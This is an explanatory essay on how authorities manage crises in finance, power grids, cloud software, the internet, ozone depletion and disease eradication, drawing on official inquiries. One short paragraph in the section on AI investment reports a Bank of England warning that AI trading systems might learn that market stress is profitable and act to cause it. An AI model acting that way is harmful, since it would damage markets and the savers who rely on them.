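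At 2:45:28, the price fell by 12.75 points in about half a second, according to Duffy (2010), the head of the exchange's owner, CME. The fall triggered an automatic five-second pause, during which traders could enter, change or cancel orders but the exchange would not carry out any trades. Prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33, and then began to rise. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51 as prices rose, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

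The exchange could pause trading without knowing who was selling, why, or what the right price was. That was fortunate, because people still disagree about the cause of the crash. The regulators' report found no market manipulation, but in 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that day that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to manipulation the following year, but people still dispute how much his orders contributed.

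One event cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery. CME designed the pause and has an interest in crediting it, but slides by the CFTC and SEC (2010) also date the rebound from that moment. Prices rose while the program was still selling, which suggests that the market had been short of buyers, and a pause gives buyers time to return. It did not restore normal conditions, however, and the futures industry body FIA reports that far fewer orders than before were waiting in the market afterwards.

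The pause also applied only to the futures. At about the same time, trading in many individual shares broke down, and some changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000. In June, the SEC approved a rule that halts trading in a share on every American exchange for five minutes if its price moves by 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The rule began as a trial covering only S&P 500 shares, and the SEC later extended it to others.

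China showed in January 2016 that a badly designed halt can do harm. Its new rule stopped trading in shares for 15 minutes if the main index fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if the fall reached 7%. As prices approached the limit, investors rushed to sell for fear of being locked in until the next day. The rule shut the market twice in its first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended it. An unexpected five-second pause gives traders time to think without giving them this reason to sell early.

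### A promise in 2012 and a deadline in 2022

In July 2012, investors feared that Spain and Italy might leave the euro and demanded more than 7.5% a year to lend to Spain for ten years. Such fears can be self-fulfilling, because higher interest makes a government less able to pay. On 26 July, Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, within its mandate. In September, the ECB announced that it would buy the bonds of governments that accepted a reform programme, with no limit set in advance.

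The European Central Bank (ECB) never had to buy any government bonds under its 2012 plan, and by the end of that year Spain could borrow at a little over 5%. European governments were also building a joint rescue fund and common bank supervision, so the ECB's promise to buy bonds may not deserve all the credit. The promise worked without purchases because investors knew that the ECB could create as many euros as it needed. They also had to believe that the plan was legal, and opponents challenged it in court until the EU's top court upheld it in 2015. The ECB had limited borrowing costs, but it could not direct Spain's economy, where more than a quarter of workers were still unemployed in 2013.

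In Britain, the trouble ten years later began with pension funds. Many used borrowed money to hold more gilts, which are British government bonds, so that their assets would rise and fall with the value of the pensions they owed. A long-dated gilt might lose 20% of its price when interest rates rise by one percentage point. A fund that had borrowed £67 to hold £100 of such gilts would lose £20 and have £13 of its own money left. To restore its original ratio of debt to assets, it would have to sell £41 of gilts. If many funds sell at once, the price falls again and they all have to sell more.

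This began after the government announced large unfunded tax cuts on 23 September 2022. Five days later, the Bank of England offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts a day until 14 October, or £65 billion in all. Long-term rates fell by about a percentage point that day. The Bank ended up buying £19.3 billion and had sold it all by mid-January.

The Bank was trying to reduce inflation and had been about to start selling gilts, so buying them without limit would have undermined its main goal. A fixed end date let it buy gilts while still pursuing that goal, and gave the funds a deadline for raising cash. In March 2023, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee recommended that such funds should be able to withstand a rise in rates of at least 2.5 percentage points. Most of the funds were based in Ireland and Luxembourg, so the Bank needed the regulators there to co-operate.

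### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

A regulatory limit works only if the measure it relies on continues to track what the authority wants to control. In 1975, Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once an authority relies on it for control, which became known as Goodhart's law. Britain was then penalising banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, to restrain credit. Banks responded by arranging for companies to borrow directly from investors under a bank guarantee. The official figures showed less credit, while companies went on borrowing. When the government abolished the penalty in 1980, the business returned to the banks and measured money growth jumped.

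The economist Robert Lucas made a related argument about forecasting in 1976. A model fitted to past data describes how people behaved under the old policy, and they may behave differently under a new one. Suppose unemployment is *u* = 6 − 0.5(*p* − *e*), where *p* is inflation and *e* is the inflation people expect, all in per cent. People expect 2%, so in a year when inflation reaches 4%, unemployment is 5%. Seeing this in the data, a government decides to keep inflation at 4% permanently. Once people expect 4%, unemployment returns to 6%, and the country has higher inflation with no lasting fall in unemployment.

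Before 2008, international rules required a bank to hold $8 of capital for every $100 of ordinary lending. Many banks set up separate companies, called off-balance-sheet vehicles, which bought loans and securities and paid for them by selling commercial paper. The bank promised to provide the cash if nobody would buy the paper. American regulators at first required no capital for most such promises, and from 2004 they required about $0.80 per $100. A bank could therefore carry much the same risk with a tenth of the capital or less.

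Viral Acharya, Philipp Schnabl and Gustavo Suarez examined the vehicles that banks funded with asset-backed commercial paper in *Securitization without risk transfer* (2013). When buyers of commercial paper withdrew in August 2007, the banks bore most of the losses and outside investors lost very little. The banks had calculated their official capital ratios correctly under the rules, but the ratios no longer measured how large a loss a bank could absorb.

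The rating agencies underestimated defaults because they relied on data from years when lenders had more reason to check their borrowers, and because their models did not allow enough for a nationwide fall in house prices. Capital rules that favoured highly rated securities increased demand for good ratings, and therefore for the loans packaged into those securities.

Regulators responded after 2008 by bringing many of these vehicles into the calculation and adding a second, cruder limit on total borrowing that ignores how risky each asset is supposed to be. A bank that shifts into assets officially classed as safe may satisfy the first limit but still be constrained by the second. Central banks also change the imagined crisis in their annual stress tests, so banks cannot prepare for only one. By Ashby's law, a regulator needs new responses as long as its banks keep inventing their own, so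 it cannot set a rule and leave it alone for twenty years, as it might with folic acid in flour.

### Whether rescues breed later risk

Rescues can also encourage risk-taking. Lenders who expect the government to save a bank have less reason to worry about how it uses their money, so it can borrow cheaply and take more risk. A Bank of England study of 26 large global banks, cited in the Commission's staff report, found that their credit ratings in 2007, before the worst of the crisis, were almost two notches higher because rating agencies expected governments to help. This saved the banks about $37 billion in borrowing costs that year. Another study estimated that American banks paid at least $14 billion extra in eight mergers that took them past $100 billion in assets, the size at which investors thought a rescue likely.

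Some economists reply that large banks borrow more cheaply because they are more efficient and less dependent on any one region. That may explain part of the difference in borrowing costs, but it does not explain why rating agencies explicitly raised large banks' ratings to reflect government support.

Hennessey and colleagues defend the rescues by comparing the two possible mistakes. If an $85 billion loan might be lost entirely, but refusing it carries a 10% chance of a collapse costing $2 trillion, the expected cost of refusing is $200 billion, so officials should lend. But bankers and their creditors can make the same calculation and predict that it will favor a rescue next time. An announcement that there will be no more rescues is hard to believe when everyone knows that officials would regret keeping to it.

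A rescue can still impose losses on shareholders. Bear Stearns's shareholders received $10 for shares that had just traded at about $30, and AIG's lost most of their stake. But the runs in 2008 were by lenders, and the lenders to both firms got their money back. Governments have since required the largest banks to issue debt whose holders take losses if the bank fails. This should make lenders more careful, provided that officials are willing to impose the losses during a panic.

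In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion in a day. American authorities guaranteed all the bank's deposits, most of which were above the insured limit. The Fed's review found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, and that supervisors had not done enough to make it fix them. Unlike AIG's supervisors in 2008, the bank's supervisors could see the main problem and had authority over the bank. Their failure to act is better evidence for the majority's complaint about unused power than much of what happened in the larger crisis of 2008.

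### Private credit, AI investment and automated trading

Stricter rules for banks have encouraged some lending to move elsewhere. Private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to companies, grew quickly after 2008. Many of these funds do not let investors withdraw at short notice, so they are less exposed to runs than Bear Stearns was. But banks lend to the funds, and outsiders know little about the quality of the loans. Two American borrowers, the car-parts maker First Brands and the car lender Tricolor, collapsed in September 2025 amid allegations that they had pledged the same assets to more than one lender.

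In December 2025, the Bank of England began an exercise to find out how banks and private funds would act in a severe downturn, with final results due in early 2027. The Bank is asking the firms what they would sell and whom they would stop lending to. In 2007, nobody could have answered those questions about the buyers of commercial paper.

The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* of the same month warned that investment in AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, and that about half of it might come from outside the technology companies, mostly as debt. If AI earns less than investors expect, lenders as well as shareholders would lose money. The dot-com crash of 2000 did limited damage to banks because shareholders bore most of the losses, so who holds the debt may matter more than whether AI shares are overpriced.

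The Bank had also warned in April 2025 that AI trading systems trained on similar data might all sell at the same time. It added that they might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it, without anyone intending this. Authorities can halt trading without knowing which of these has happened, but the halt has to cover every market in which the systems trade.

Despite these warnings, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee lowered its benchmark for British banks' capital in December 2025, from 14% of their risk-weighted assets to 13%. It judged that the banks had become safer and that a lower requirement would help them lend. The committee may be right about the banks, but bank capital rules do not apply to the private funds that have taken over some of their lending.

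## Power cuts, software outages and the limits of infrastructure oversight

Central banks could stop the runs of 2008 because they had days to act and could create money. Power grid operators may have only minutes, and must manage with the lines and power stations already running.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies make serious accidents inevitable, however well people run them. He sorted systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. In what he called complex systems, parts can interact in ways that operators did not plan for and cannot quickly understand. In linear systems, such as assembly lines, parts interact in an expected order.

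His main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open in 1979 and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light in the control room went out, but this meant only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument indicated that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

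Perrow thought that each kind of system needs a different kind of authority.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear interactions | Central or local authority (most factories) | Central authority (dams, power grids) |
| Complex interactions | Local authority (universities) | Both at once (nuclear plants) |

When interactions are complex, the people nearest the problem need freedom to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling leaves no time for that and requires everyone to carry out prescribed steps immediately. Perrow concluded that no organisation could meet both demands, and recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

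Perrow's theory is hard to test because he offered no measure of complexity or coupling. If a supposedly dangerous system runs safely for decades, a defender can say it was less complex than it looked. He also classed power grids among the linear systems, which looks doubtful in light of later blackouts.

### Aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), they described US Navy aircraft carriers, whose crews launch and land planes at short intervals beside fuel and weapons. The crew follows a strict hierarchy in quiet periods. When flying gets busy, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor who sees danger can stop flight operations.

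This is a direct reply to Perrow, because it describes an organisation that switches between central and local authority as conditions change. The switch works because the crew trains constantly and everyone learns the same rules. But an aircraft carrier has one commander and a very large budget, while the people who run a power grid work for dozens of companies and many never meet.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many near misses, although the weapons had looked like a good case for the Berkeley researchers because the armed forces had money, discipline and every reason to be careful, and there had been no accidental nuclear war. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm.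 At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the alarm sound as the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway.

Some of the safeguards created new dangers. The air force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if the station went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or the radio had failed. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base with four nuclear bombs on board. If one had exploded and destroyed the radar, commanders might have thought a war had begun.

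Sagan judged that the evidence favoured Perrow. But someone did stop the fighters, and a defender of the Berkeley view can count that as a backup that worked. Sagan's evidence about learning is harder to answer. Officers often hid mistakes or reported them as successes to protect their careers, so the organisation did not learn from its mistakes as a carrier crew is supposed to.

### Ohio, August 2003

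On 14 August 2003, an estimated 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start to FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. Shortly after 3 p.m., the grid there could still have survived the loss of any one of more than 800 components.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
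| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software fails, and nothing alerts the operators |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility, AEP, phones about a line that briefly disconnected; FirstEnergy has no alarm for it |
| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | Two more do the same |
| 15:42 | A FirstEnergy operator tells the computer staff that something is badly wrong |
| 16:05:57 | The overloaded Sammis–Star line disconnects |
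| 16:13 | More than 508 generating units have shut down |

People outside FirstEnergy had better information than its own operators. The company's computers kept sending correct data to AEP and to MISO, the organisation responsible for coordinating the region's grid. But MISO's staff had to look up which line each alarm referred to, and they missed the important ones. Around three o'clock, their software was also listing several hundred possible violations. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that two servers had failed but did not tell the control room. FirstEnergy's emergency limit on how much the Sammis–Star line could carry was also about 22% higher than the one its neighbours and MISO used.

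The Task Force calculated that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about 22% of the area's total that day, before 16:05:57. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for this and did not disconnect customers manually. MISO lacked clear authority over the company, which had not signed MISO's agreement, but the investigators thought MISO should have issued orders anyway.

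The Sammis–Star line went out of service about an hour after the first major line did. After that, nobody could have intervened. Protective devices on other lines could not distinguish heavy loads from short circuits and disconnected those lines, which pushed the current onto the remaining lines. The blackout reached its full extent within seven minutes.

The causes were ordinary, such as untrimmed trees and an alarm system that failed without alerting operators. The Task Force concluded that people could have prevented the blackout, and its evidence points more to a lack of assigned responsibility for the whole system than to a system that nobody could control. Hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was. An operator who prevented the disaster by blacking out a fifth of Cleveland would have had trouble proving that it would otherwise have happened.

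### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power within about a minute and a half. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) puts the number of people affected at 55 million. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that parts of Spain had no electricity for up to 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, which took more than ten months to explain what had happened.

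This was the first major European blackout caused by excessive voltage. Voltage depends partly on reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid to maintain its electric and magnetic fields. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Power stations and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it. If the voltage gets too high, a generator disconnects to protect its equipment. If that generator had been absorbing reactive power, the voltage rises further and the next generator may disconnect too.

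ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) gives the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

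Earlier that day, the French and Spanish grid operators had calmed power swings with measures that also raised the voltage. When the voltage was low during those swings, the Spanish operator had disconnected some of its shunt reactors, which lower the voltage. At 12:32 only about 58% of its reactor capacity was connected, and staff could not connect the rest in time because they switched the reactors manually.

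Other sources of voltage control were missing because of how companies had set up their plants and how officials had written the rules. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. If such a plant absorbed 10 units while producing 100, it absorbed only 5 when its output fell to 50, even if the grid needed more. Some conventional power stations gave less voltage support than the rules required and faced no financial consequence. Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, so the voltage could not rise much above Spain's limit before generators began to disconnect.

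The Spanish grid's automatic defence was to cut off customers, but this could not stop the collapse. Cutting demand would have relieved the overloaded lines in Ohio, but in Spain it lightened the load on the lines, which tended to raise a voltage that was already too high. In Ashby's terms, the grid's response did not suit the disturbance.

The operator could not see everything either. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that net demand rose by about 317 megawatts in the minute before the large disconnections. The panel could not tell whether customers had used more electricity or whether small generators, mainly rooftop solar, had switched off.

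The Iberian blackout supports Perrow's argument more strongly than the Ohio case does. Several reasonable arrangements combined in a way nobody had expected, and once large plants began to disconnect, people had 24 seconds to respond. But automatic equipment can adjust voltage far faster than that, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* says the solutions it recommends can already be deployed. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by British energy researchers, rejects the claim that too much renewable energy caused the collapse. A wind or solar plant can help to control voltage if its owner equips it to do so and the rules require it.

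### What mandatory standards changed

Before 2003, North American utilities followed reliability standards that their own organisation, NERC, had set by a vote of its members. An auditor could find a utility deficient, but nobody could make it fix the problem. Under the Energy Policy Act of 2005, NERC and the federal energy regulator, FERC, could enforce 83 standards from June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Florida Power & Light paid $25 million over a blackout in 2008.

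Mandatory standards did not end cascading blackouts. In September 2011, the loss of one transmission line in Arizona led within 11 minutes to a blackout affecting about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico. FERC and NERC found that operators again knew too little about conditions on neighbouring grids.

Texas came within minutes of a worse blackout in February 2021, when freezing weather disabled many of its power stations. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, kept the grid from collapsing by ordering utilities to disconnect as much as 20,000 megawatts of demand, a step FirstEnergy had failed to take. But ERCOT could not keep people's homes warm, and more than 200 people died, many of them from cold. FERC and NERC had recommended better winter protection for power stations after a freeze in 2011, but no national standard had required it.

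The worst blackouts are so rare that it is hard to measure how much the standards have helped. If a blackout the size of the one in 2003 would happen on average every 20 years without them, there would still be a 39% chance of having none in the 19 years since 2007, by luck alone. Smaller outages are more frequent, but storms cause many of them, and the weather varies from year to year.

The effect on tree contacts should be easier to see, since one standard requires utilities to keep trees away from major lines. Such contacts are now rare, but systematic reporting began only after the 2003 blackout, so there is no good earlier figure for comparison. Paul Hines, Jay Apt and Sarosh Talukdar, in *Large Blackouts in North America* (2009), found that large blackouts had not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006. Their data end just before the standards became enforceable, so they show no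 progress under the voluntary system but can't show whether enforceable standards have helped.

### Why large blackouts are not rarer

Hines and colleagues also confirmed that blackout sizes roughly follow a power law, so very large blackouts are much more common than the small ones would suggest. Under one simple power law, one in ten blackouts above 1,000 megawatts also exceeds 10,000 megawatts. If sizes instead followed an exponential distribution, in which blackouts above 1,000 megawatts exceeded that threshold by an average of 1,000 megawatts, only about one in 8,100 would.

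Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson, David Newman and their colleagues proposed that two opposing pressures keep a power grid close to a critical point, where a small failure occasionally grows into a huge one. Growing demand pushes the grid towards its limits, and engineers pull it back by strengthening lines that fail. The grid reaches this state without anyone intending it, as utilities try to avoid both blackouts and unnecessary expense.

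*Blackout Mitigation Assessment in Power Transmission Systems* (2003) reports that, in the group's computer model, measures that suppress small blackouts can make large ones more likely. If operators get better at handling minor overloads, the lines stay in service and nobody strengthens them, so the grid runs closer to its limits until something happens that the operators cannot handle.

Suppose a region has ten blackouts of 100 megawatts a year and one of 10,000 megawatts every ten years. On average it loses 2,000 megawatts a year, half of it from the large blackouts. A programme that halves the number of small blackouts but makes large ones happen every six years would look like a success in most years, even though it would raise the average loss to about 2,170 megawatts a year.

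The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the sizes themselves. In *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (2009), Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman found that a power law was plausible for American blackouts. However, only about 59 blackouts were large enough to include in the fit, and they could not rule out some other distributions. Even if blackouts do follow a power law, that does not establish the cause. Jean Carlson and John Doyle showed that a system can produce a power law because engineers designed it to withstand common failures cheaply, leaving it exposed to rare ones.

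The model's prediction also depends on its assumption that engineers strengthen lines only after failures. Real planners must also show in advance that the grid can survive the loss of any single major component. If they enforce that requirement while operators get better at handling small faults, the grid need not drift towards its limits. The model is better read as a warning against judging a grid by how many small outages it has. Deliberate small blackouts can even protect the grid. FirstEnergy could have cut 1,500 megawatts, about one-fortieth of what the region eventually lost.

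### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The software that crashed computers around the world on 19 July 2024 had a single owner, unlike a power grid, whose failures could be blamed on divided authority among its many owners. CrowdStrike, the American security company that owns the software, sends its customers' computers frequent updates that describe new methods of attack. One update crashed machines running Windows. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices. That was under 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

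CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to an update that required the program to examine 21 pieces of information when the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the last one, it read memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed. The mismatch had existed since February, but tests had missed it because they allowed any value in the last field, so the program never had to read it. The software that checked updates before release was also built on the assumption that there would be 21.

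Nobody outside CrowdStrike had much chance of catching the fault. Microsoft's certification programme tested each new version of CrowdStrike's program with the update files that existed at the time, but CrowdStrike could send new files afterwards. Many cautious customers chose to run an older version of the program, but they had no such choice about the update files, which went to every version that had the feature that used them.

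CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). This protected computers that had not yet received the update but did little for those that had already crashed, many of which needed repair by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the affected program's installations to come back online.

Since its faulty update crashed about 8.5 million machines in July 2024, CrowdStrike has begun to release such updates in stages and lets customers control when they receive them. If it had first sent the faulty file to one in every thousand of those machines and then waited, it would have crashed about 8,500 of them. Delaying updates carries a risk, since an attacker could strike machines that are still waiting for protection. Even so, CrowdStrike had the knowledge and the power to prevent this failure. Central control made it worse, because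 one mistake reached every customer at once.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, an outage began at its largest group of data centres, in Northern Virginia, and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. It took down many internet services, including the messaging apps Signal and Snapchat.

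The outage began in the system that tells other computers where to find DynamoDB, an AWS database. One program regularly writes a new list of addresses, and three copies of another program put it into use. AWS runs three so that the system can survive the loss of one. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how they got in each other's way:

1. One copy checked that its list was newer than the one in use, and then ran into long delays.
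2. Another copy put a much newer list into use and started to delete old ones.
3. The delayed copy, relying on its earlier check, replaced the new list with its old one.
4. The clean-up deleted that old list while it was in use, so the database had no addresses at all.

None of the copies could then repair the fault. As with the bomber at Thule, a safeguard had created a new way for the system to fail.

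AWS's engineers could see the fault and had full authority to fix it. They identified the source in 50 minutes and had restored the addresses by 2:25 in the morning, but the outage continued for almost twelve more hours. A system that manages AWS's physical servers needed to renew contact with a very large number of them, and attempts expired before it could finish. If, for example, it could renew 1,000 servers in the time allowed and 5,000 were waiting, most attempts would expire and go back into the queue, and the system would spend its time on work it would have to repeat. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines.

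As the backlog cleared, automatic health checks tested new servers before their network connections were ready, marked them as faulty and took working equipment out of service. Engineers had to switch off part of this automation to restore capacity. The outage also kept some customers outside Virginia from signing in. Customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could use them, but for nearly three hours customers could not open a request for help.

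AWS then disabled the faulty automation worldwide until it could fix the problem. An owner can halt its own software much more easily than a regulator can halt an industry. But AWS could not control the recovery, even though it owned the whole system, because its engineers had never practised bringing back so many servers at once.

Outsiders get less information about an AWS outage than about a blackout. European law requires an expert panel after a major grid failure, while AWS sets its own criteria for which failures warrant a public summary. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* criticises the summary of this outage for not explaining why the recovery took so long. Some journalists blamed the departure of experienced staff, but the public evidence neither confirms this nor rules it out. In November 2025, European financial supervisors included AWS among the technology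 suppliers they will oversee directly, which lets them question the company, but only about risks to finance.

### How the internet avoids congestion

The internet suffered congestion collapse in October 1986. Van Jacobson reported in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988) that a connection between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, where he worked, and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards away, had slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Computers that received no confirmation of their data sent it again, which filled the network with copies and caused further delays.

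Jacobson's remedy had each computer adjust its own sending rate, with no one directing traffic. A computer sends data in small packets and waits for the recipient to confirm them. While confirmations arrive, it speeds up by about one packet per round trip. When a packet goes missing, it treats the loss as a sign of congestion and halves its rate.

This rule also pushes computers towards equal shares. Suppose two computers share a link that can carry 20 packets per round trip, and both lose a packet whenever their combined traffic reaches that limit.

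| Times the link has filled | A's rate | B's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | 13 | 7 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 10.75 | 9.25 |

After the link first fills, A drops to 8 and B to 2, and each then adds 5 before the link fills again. Both gain the same amount between drops, but the faster one loses more with each drop, so the gap between them halves each time. Dah-Ming Chiu and Raj Jain analysed this effect mathematically in 1989. Neither computer needs any information about the link's capacity or the other's existence.

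No central operator could set the sending rate of every computer on earth many times a second, but people designed rules that make one unnecessary. Jacobson and his colleagues wrote these rules into a widely used version of Unix, and in 1989 the internet's standards body required connected computers to follow them. Most users have never heard of the rules and keep their machines' default settings. A small group thus set bounds on the internet's traffic through a shared standard, without directing it.

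Internet traffic keeps flowing because computers slow down when a link is congested, but nobody enforces this. A computer that doesn't slow down gets more of the link, and the others get less. Sally Floyd and Kevin Fall warned in 1999 that enough such traffic could bring back congestive collapse. In 2016, Google introduced BBR, a method that estimates the capacity of a link instead of waiting for lost packets, and soon used it for YouTube. Ranysha Ware and colleagues (2019) discussed tests in which one BBR connection took about 40% of a link that it shared with as many as 16 ordinary ones, when an equal share would have been about 6%. Google has since revised BBR, but it didn't need anyone's permission to deploy it, and a company with enough traffic can change how links are shared for everybody.

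Local rules kept the internet working but helped bring down the Spanish grid. A computer that sends data more slowly leaves more capacity for others, whereas a generator that disconnected in Spain raised the voltage for its neighbours and made them more likely to disconnect too. Congestion on the internet is also easier to manage, because a lost packet can be resent a fraction of a second later, while a grid has to match supply and demand continuously. Rules can still make each generator's response help the rest, for example by requiring it to absorb more reactive power as the voltage rises. A grid authority would have to choose such a rule years in advance and check that every plant follows it, but it would not have to intervene during the 24 seconds.

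## Cases in which an authority set out to steer a whole system

Governments hold official inquiries after blackouts and bank runs but rarely after years when nothing went wrong. If authorities made 100 attempts to control a system and 60 succeeded, someone who read only the inquiries would find 40 failures and no successes. That reader might also put too much blame on divided authority. It contributed to the financial crisis of 2008 and the Ohio blackout, but 193 countries share authority over civil aviation, and flying has become steadily safer for fifty years. A fair test therefore has to include authorities that tried to steer a whole system and succeeded.

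### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Manufacturers once put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. These gases rise to the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light, and release chlorine that destroys ozone. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and they later agreed to ban them. According to UNEP's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*, the treaty now has 198 parties, which have phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances.

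Governments cut the use of ozone-depleting chemicals together, not through a single institution. They negotiated common rules in the Montreal Protocol, and each applied them to its own companies. Members may not trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so each country that joined left non-members with fewer suppliers and customers. Richer members also paid poorer ones to switch to alternatives, through a fund that had received nearly $5.1 billion by May 2023.

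The prospect of regulation helped to create the CFC substitutes that made compliance affordable. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had largely stopped looking for replacements in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and started again in 1986 as governments moved towards a treaty. This timing suggests that industry would not have abandoned CFCs on its own, even though companies such as DuPont could profit from replacements.

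Scientists can also check compliance without relying on anyone's reports. CFC-11 breaks down slowly, so if nobody makes more of it, the amount in the air should fall at a predictable pace. After 2012 it fell only about half as fast as before. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* puts emissions in 2014 to 2016 at 25% above their earlier average, and traces at least 40 to 60% of the rise to eastern China. Axios' *Abrupt turnaround* (2021) reports that China responded with new inspections and enforcement. Between 2018 and 2019, global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, to 52,000 tonnes a year. Monitoring and enforcement had worked, but it took more than five years from the start of the rise.

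The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly than emissions have fallen. UNEP expects ozone over the Antarctic to return to its 1980 level around 2066, while ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives the 2070s. Scientists attribute the size of the 2026 hole to unusual winds and estimate that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air still held as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as it did in 2000. Many companies replaced CFCs with gases that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, and governments had to amend the treaty in 2016 to limit those too.

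### Smallpox and malaria

In January 1967, the World Health Organization (WHO) began a ten-year programme to eradicate smallpox. The 1977 paper *Smallpox eradication* estimates that there were 10 to 15 million cases in 44 countries in 1967. By December 1976, health workers knew of only two active cases. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO's member states declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

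The WHO led this effort but paid for little of it. According to the Center for Global Development, the campaign cost about $23 million a year, and the affected countries paid roughly two-thirds of that. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, a chapter of the WHO's official history, reports that the organization's regular budget seldom provided more than $2.4 million a year. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. According to Bunk, the United States was the largest donor, partly because President Lyndon Johnson wanted to improve the country's image during the Vietnam War.

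The WHO could succeed with so little money because it did not have to vaccinate everyone. If each patient infects five others, mass vaccination has to protect about 80% of the population before the disease dies out. The alternative is to find each patient quickly and vaccinate the people nearby. If this prevents 90% of new infections, each patient infects 0.5 others on average, and 1,000 cases shrink to about one after ten rounds of infection. This requires fewer doses but much better information. In India, searchers went from village to village with a picture of a smallpox patient, and the campaign offered rewards to people who reported a case.

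Governments could still defeat the search by hiding cases, as Iran and Iraq did in the early 1970s and *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* reports that Somalia did in 1976. The WHO had no power to punish them, though some health workers in South Asia did vaccinate resisting villagers by force. The official history may also make the campaign look more orderly than it was, since several of the people who wrote it had run the campaign. But even a campaign veteran's account in Healio (2013) says that the campaign won "by a very narrow margin".

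The WHO launched a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955 and gave up the goal in 1969. The same institution ran the smallpox campaign in the same period, so the difference in outcome probably lay in the diseases. Smallpox causes an unmistakable rash, does not persist in animals, and could be prevented with one dose of a vaccine that survived tropical heat. Malaria had no vaccine, people can carry it without symptoms, and it is spread by mosquitoes, many of which became resistant to the insecticide DDT.

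### Fifty years of safer flights

One airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, which describes research by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra. The risk fell by about 7% a year, halving every decade.

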